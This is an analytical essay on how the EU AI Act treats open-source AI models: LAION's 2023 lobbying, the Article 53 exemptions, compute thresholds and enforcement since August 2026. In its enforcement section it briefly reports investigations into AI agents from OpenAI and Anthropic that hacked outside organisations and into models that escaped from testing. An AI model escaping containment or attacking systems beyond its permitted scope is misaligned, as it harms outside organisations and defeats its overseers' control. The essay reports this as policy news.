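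An exemption for open source could invite similar behaviour. A company might publish a model's weights, call it open source and earn money from related services while escaping duties that its closed competitors had to meet. Warso also warned of loopholes but did not describe one. LAION's strict definition offers some protection, because few companies want to publish all their training data. Another remedy is to end the exemption where commercial activity begins, as Stability AI's amendments would have partly done.

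Open Future suggested a different approach on 11 May 2023, the day the parliamentary committees adopted their text. Keller objected that Article 28b seemed to assume that every developer was a large company "with almost infinite resources". The article could protect the big firms by making it impossible for small ones to comply. Keller proposed two levels of duties:

- All foundation models, including open-source ones, would have to meet basic requirements, such as risk management and documentation.
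- Models that are deployed at scale, or that a developer puts on the market for commercial purposes, would have to meet additional requirements, even if they are open source.

This gives open developers some relief without letting them ignore risks altogether. LAION and its allies built on the idea in their July paper. Keller also wanted developers of all kinds of AI to disclose their training data, which would be a small burden for LAION but a large one for closed companies.

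The second level's reliance on user numbers is a particular problem for open models. A volunteer group can't control how many people use its model, so if the model becomes popular, the group could face duties it has no means of meeting. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger. Seger and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might need only a few answers from a model to find a critical weakness in important infrastructure. A threshold based on what a model can do would address this better, though regulators would need reliable tests of dangerous abilities.

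### Whether the risk lies in the model or its use

LAION wrote in September 2023 that regulation should focus on applications. Google had lobbied for much the same principle. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a paper in which Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Google wanted the companies that adapt a model for a high-risk task to be responsible for complying. Microsoft saw no need for a special section on general-purpose AI.

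This complicates Keller's warning that the rules would protect the technology giants, since two of them were trying to prevent such rules. The warning could still be right, because a group of volunteers may not be able to afford a duty that Google dislikes but can pay for.

Regulating use works well when a company sells a product. If the product ranks job applicants, for example, an authority can inspect it and fine the company, whichever model is inside. Regulating use works badly against a criminal who downloads a model and runs it in private. The police can prosecute the criminal afterwards, but only the model's developers could have examined the model beforehand. The case for duties on open models is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for bias or error in ordinary products. It also depends on whether the model gives criminals something they could not easily get elsewhere.

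OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight language model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological and hacking tasks, as a well-equipped attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and added at most a little biological ability beyond that of other open models. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but it used the method Seger and colleagues had asked for, and in this case the findings supported release.

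Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps of retraining meant to defeat them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing subject, and they lost none of the unrelated abilities that the researchers tested. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Researchers at EleutherAI, LAION's ally in July 2023, took part, which supports the claim that open developers can contribute to safety. The study also supports Warso's view that some risks are best handled during development.

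Hacking skills are harder to filter out. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model. This is probably because finding a flaw in software draws on the same general programming ability that makes the model useful. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and nobody can now withdraw them.

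The same skills help defenders, who can run the model on their own code without showing that code to a supplier. A test score doesn't measure whether attackers or defenders will gain more. LAION's position assumed that an open model was a component that became dangerous only in somebody's product. That was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2026 an open model could pass most of a hacking test as soon as a user had downloaded it. European rules can only partly address this, because a criminal can use a model published anywhere in the world.

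## What the final Act gave open models, and what the letter contributed

In the December 2023 trilogue, Parliament and the Council agreed on rules for large models that neither had proposed. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) says the negotiators took the term "general-purpose AI" from the Council and kept Parliament's idea of putting binding duties in the Act itself. They had argued until the end over whether to have binding duties. In November, France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead.

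On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that a compromise document would exempt open-source models from most of the Act. Duties on copyright, training data and systemic risk would still apply. Parliament and the Council agreed on the deal two days later.

### The exemptions in the text of July 2026

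The Act treats systems and models separately. A system is a finished application, such as ChatGPT, and a model is the trained network that it runs on, such as GPT-4.

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts systems released under an open-source licence unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which requires transparency about chatbots and generated content. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendments left this exemption unchanged. The exemption removes very few duties, because nearly all the Act's duties for systems fall on the categories it leaves out. For example, it covers an open-source spam filter, whose developers had almost nothing to comply with anyway, but the developers of an open-source chatbot must still make sure people know that they are talking to a machine. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus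 on AI* (2026) added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and this ban also applies to open-source systems.

For models, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties. The provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and show it to authorities on request;
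- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from both documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, according to Recital 104, an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

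Parliament's Article 28b imposed many more duties than the final Act. The Act dropped the requirements for a quality management system, registration and independent experts for ordinary general-purpose models, whether open or closed. Most of the relief for open developers therefore came from cutting everyone's duties, and the open-source exemption added a little more.

### Which models count as open

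A provider qualifies by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its parameters and information on its architecture and use. Unlike LAION's letter, the Act doesn't expressly require providers to release the training data or any code, so an open-weight model can qualify without them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are stricter about licences than about data. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require one from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama models would not qualify. Safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't single out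 particular groups.

The provider also can't earn money from access to the model. It would lose the exemption if it charged businesses but let academics use the model for free, or if it offered the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements. But it may sell optional support, or a premium version with more features, as long as the model itself stays free. This is more lenient for start-ups than Parliament's text, under which paid technical support counted as a sign of commercial activity.

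Parliament had also left it unclear whether uploading a model counted as placing it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads as one way to place a model on the market. But a volunteer group could argue that it falls outside the rules, because the legal definition still requires a commercial activity.

### Three models compared

A developer first has to work out how much computing it used in training. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk. The examples below assume a dense transformer, a common design for language models in which every parameter works on every token. For some large models of this kind, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

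C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the operations needed for each parameter and token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Duties if the model is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Normally none, since the model is not general-purpose |
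| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | All four duties in Article 53, an EU representative if the provider is abroad, and the duties for systemic risk |

The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, falls just below the threshold and would have crossed it with 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission's earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22, which the 7-billion-parameter model would have exceeded, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the threshold after noticing that several of its smaller examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did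 not think the Act should cover. The higher threshold may help groups like LAION more than the open-source exemption does. LAION's best-known models also fall outside the general-purpose category because they match images with captions but generate neither.

The middle example has as many parameters as the largest version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, whose developers also don't need a representative in the EU. If a provider released a model this size under a licence that failed the Commission's test, it would have to provide the full documentation.

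The largest example is about the size of Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model. Its provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, which makes sense only until anyone can download the weights.

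Both thresholds may change. The Commission is legally required to update the criteria for systemic risk as technology develops, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The lower threshold comes from the guidelines of 18 July 2025. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint but could refer to a revised version.

Some critics have called the upper threshold too high, and others too low. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, thought it ten times too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he called for minimum standards for open models from 10^24 operations. For models of around 10^23, he recommended a ban on open release, because users can easily strip out the safeguards. According to the Commission's later figures, training a model with one billion parameters typically takes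 10^23 operations, so Hacker's ban would have covered models small enough to run on a phone.

Jenia Jitsev of LAION rejected the threshold in principle, arguing that a more capable model is not necessarily more harmful and that regulating by capability has no scientific basis (Kazeeva 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*). This is in tension with the July 2023 paper, in which LAION and its allies proposed stricter duties above a threshold.

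### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

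The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These investigations concern models that escaped from testing, not open releases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism that enforcement was too slow and short of resources.

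Open models will be harder to police. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the Act already applies on paper to powerful open models from abroad, but that a representative in the EU has no control over copies of a model. It wanted the AI Office to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

### What became of LAION's demands

LAION's main request was that open-source developers be able to reasonably comply. They now can if their models fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A project that publishes its training data can summarise it without much trouble, and the copyright policy is burdensome but possible to meet. The Act makes no allowance for openness above the threshold, although LAION had asked Parliament to distinguish open models from closed services. Few open-source projects of the kind LAION had in mind can afford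 to train models that large.

LAION had also objected to treating all models alike, and the Act largely met this objection. General-purpose models are not automatically high-risk, and the smallest usually fall outside the rules for models. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and even then it has to document only its own changes. This protects the specialised and local models that LAION had worried about.

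The negotiators kept the term "general purpose AI", which LAION had wanted Parliament to reconsider. The Commission has since tied the term to the amount of computing used to train a model, which depends on the size of the model and its training data. LAION had named data and computing power among the factors that matter, and developers now have a clearer test than the one LAION had complained about.

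The deal did not include public computing. Hacker complained that the negotiators should have announced billions of euros for computing, chips and talent alongside it. The money came through other programmes. In 2024 the EU changed the rules of its joint supercomputing programme to create "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public machines. In 2025 the Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, the number Christoph Schuhmann had said Europe should aim for. In September 2025 the research centre in Jülich opened a supercomputer called JUPITER with about 24,000 such chips, close to the 25,000 Schuhmann had wanted to begin with.

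The EU came close to the scale LAION had asked for, but not to the purpose. LAION wanted a facility for open-source foundation models, with a secure area for testing the most dangerous systems. The AI factories also serve companies that keep their models closed, and the gigafactories depend heavily on private investors.

### Does the exemption reward openness in name only?

Open Future had campaigned for open-source developers but opposed the exemption for models. A few days after the deal, Paul Keller argued that separate tiers for ordinary and very powerful models already gave open projects enough room, and that the exemption mainly helps projects that don't want to write documentation, since good ones do so anyway. A company could publish its weights under an open licence and then be "less transparent and less well-documented" than its closed competitors. Keller wanted the negotiators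 to keep the exemption for systems and delete the one for models.

Iana Kazeeva, a researcher at an Austrian software institute, made a similar criticism after the Act became law. The Act never defines open-source AI, and its conditions omit the training code and any information about the data, both of which are part of the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition. Kazeeva expects developers to respond with "openish" models that give users a false sense of security. She also thinks providers outside the EU benefit most, because the exemption from appointing a representative helps only them.

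The complaint about foreign providers is weaker. A European provider doesn't need a representative because authorities can reach it directly. The exemption spares a foreign volunteer group an expense that might have led it to keep its model out of Europe, but it leaves the AI Office without a local contact.

The official defence is that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions makes them transparent enough. The economic argument is reasonable, but nobody can learn from the weights how the developer tested the model or what went wrong. The case for not requiring developers to publish the training data is stronger. In a forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a member of the Initiative's staff described lawmakers' worries about privacy and about copyright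 rules that differ between countries. If the law required fully open data, every model trained on a dataset might lose its open-source status because of one copyrighted image in it that nobody could redistribute.

This justifies letting developers keep some data private, but not excusing them from describing their tests. Since 2025, the Commission's rules on licences have closed part of the loophole, but not the part that worried Keller, because a model can have a free licence and still be poorly documented. The exemption also gives a large company the same relief as a group of volunteers. Limiting it to small or non-commercial providers would have answered most of the criticism.

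### Evidence of the letter's influence

Parliament's committees adopted an exemption for open-source components 13 days after LAION's letter, but expressly denied it to foundation models, which were LAION's main concern. The letter may not have prompted the exemption, since GitHub had been lobbying on the Act since 2021.

Kazeeva's article is inconsistent about when the exemption began, dating it to the December 2023 deal in one place and quoting Parliament's June version in another. The June text exempted components, and the December deal added the relief for large models. LAION's influence therefore depends mostly on what happened between those dates.

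Several groups wanted lighter rules at the time. LAION's allies had proposed tiered duties in their July paper, and Keller called the final tiers "very similar" to that proposal but did not say that negotiators had used it. The exemption for open models can't have come from the proposal, which did not include one. LAION's September letter called for rules that favour open models, but it suggested no legal wording.

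In September 2023 Meta proposed deleting the sentence that excluded foundation models from Parliament's exemption, and Kazeeva sees its approach reflected in the final Act. The match is only partial, because Meta wanted duties only for high-risk uses, whereas the Act imposes some on all general-purpose models. The negotiators also ignored Meta's request to extend the exemption to licences that were merely similar to open-source ones. Many others lobbied too. Members of the European Parliament held 277 meetings about AI in 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited by Kazeeva.

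The three governments had more power than any of these groups because they could hold up the deal in the Council. They also had companies to protect. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo named France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha as open-source companies that had criticised the planned rules, in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*. Pressure from these governments is the most plausible reason the duties for ordinary models became so light. It explains the special treatment of open models less well, since the governments had opposed binding rules for closed models too.

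Only the Open Source Initiative's staff member claims to have created the exemption. They wrote in the same forum discussion, "I was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI", and explained that this was in an earlier job for the EU. The claim is believable, but it is an undated passing remark that could refer to the June text or the December deal. It also doesn't mention LAION or explain whose arguments were persuasive. The staff member recalls that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. The precise definition LAION offered in April 2023 had therefore apparently made little impression on lawmakers, and the final Act adopted a looser one.

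The Open Source Initiative has better evidence of influence than LAION does, though on a later document, the code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act. It took part in the drafting and objected to a rule that would have required open-source developers to restrict how people use their models. The third draft, in March 2025, made such restrictions optional. LAION can't point to any comparable change. Its letter went to about nine members of the European Parliament, and neither Open Future nor Reuters mentioned it when they reported on the December compromise.

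The letter's visible effects were on the debate among supporters of open source. Open Future answered it within four days, and by July LAION was working with Open Future, GitHub and Hugging Face on proposals detailed enough for negotiators to use. The letter may have helped bring LAION into that group, but most of the other members had their own reasons to lobby and would probably have done so anyway.
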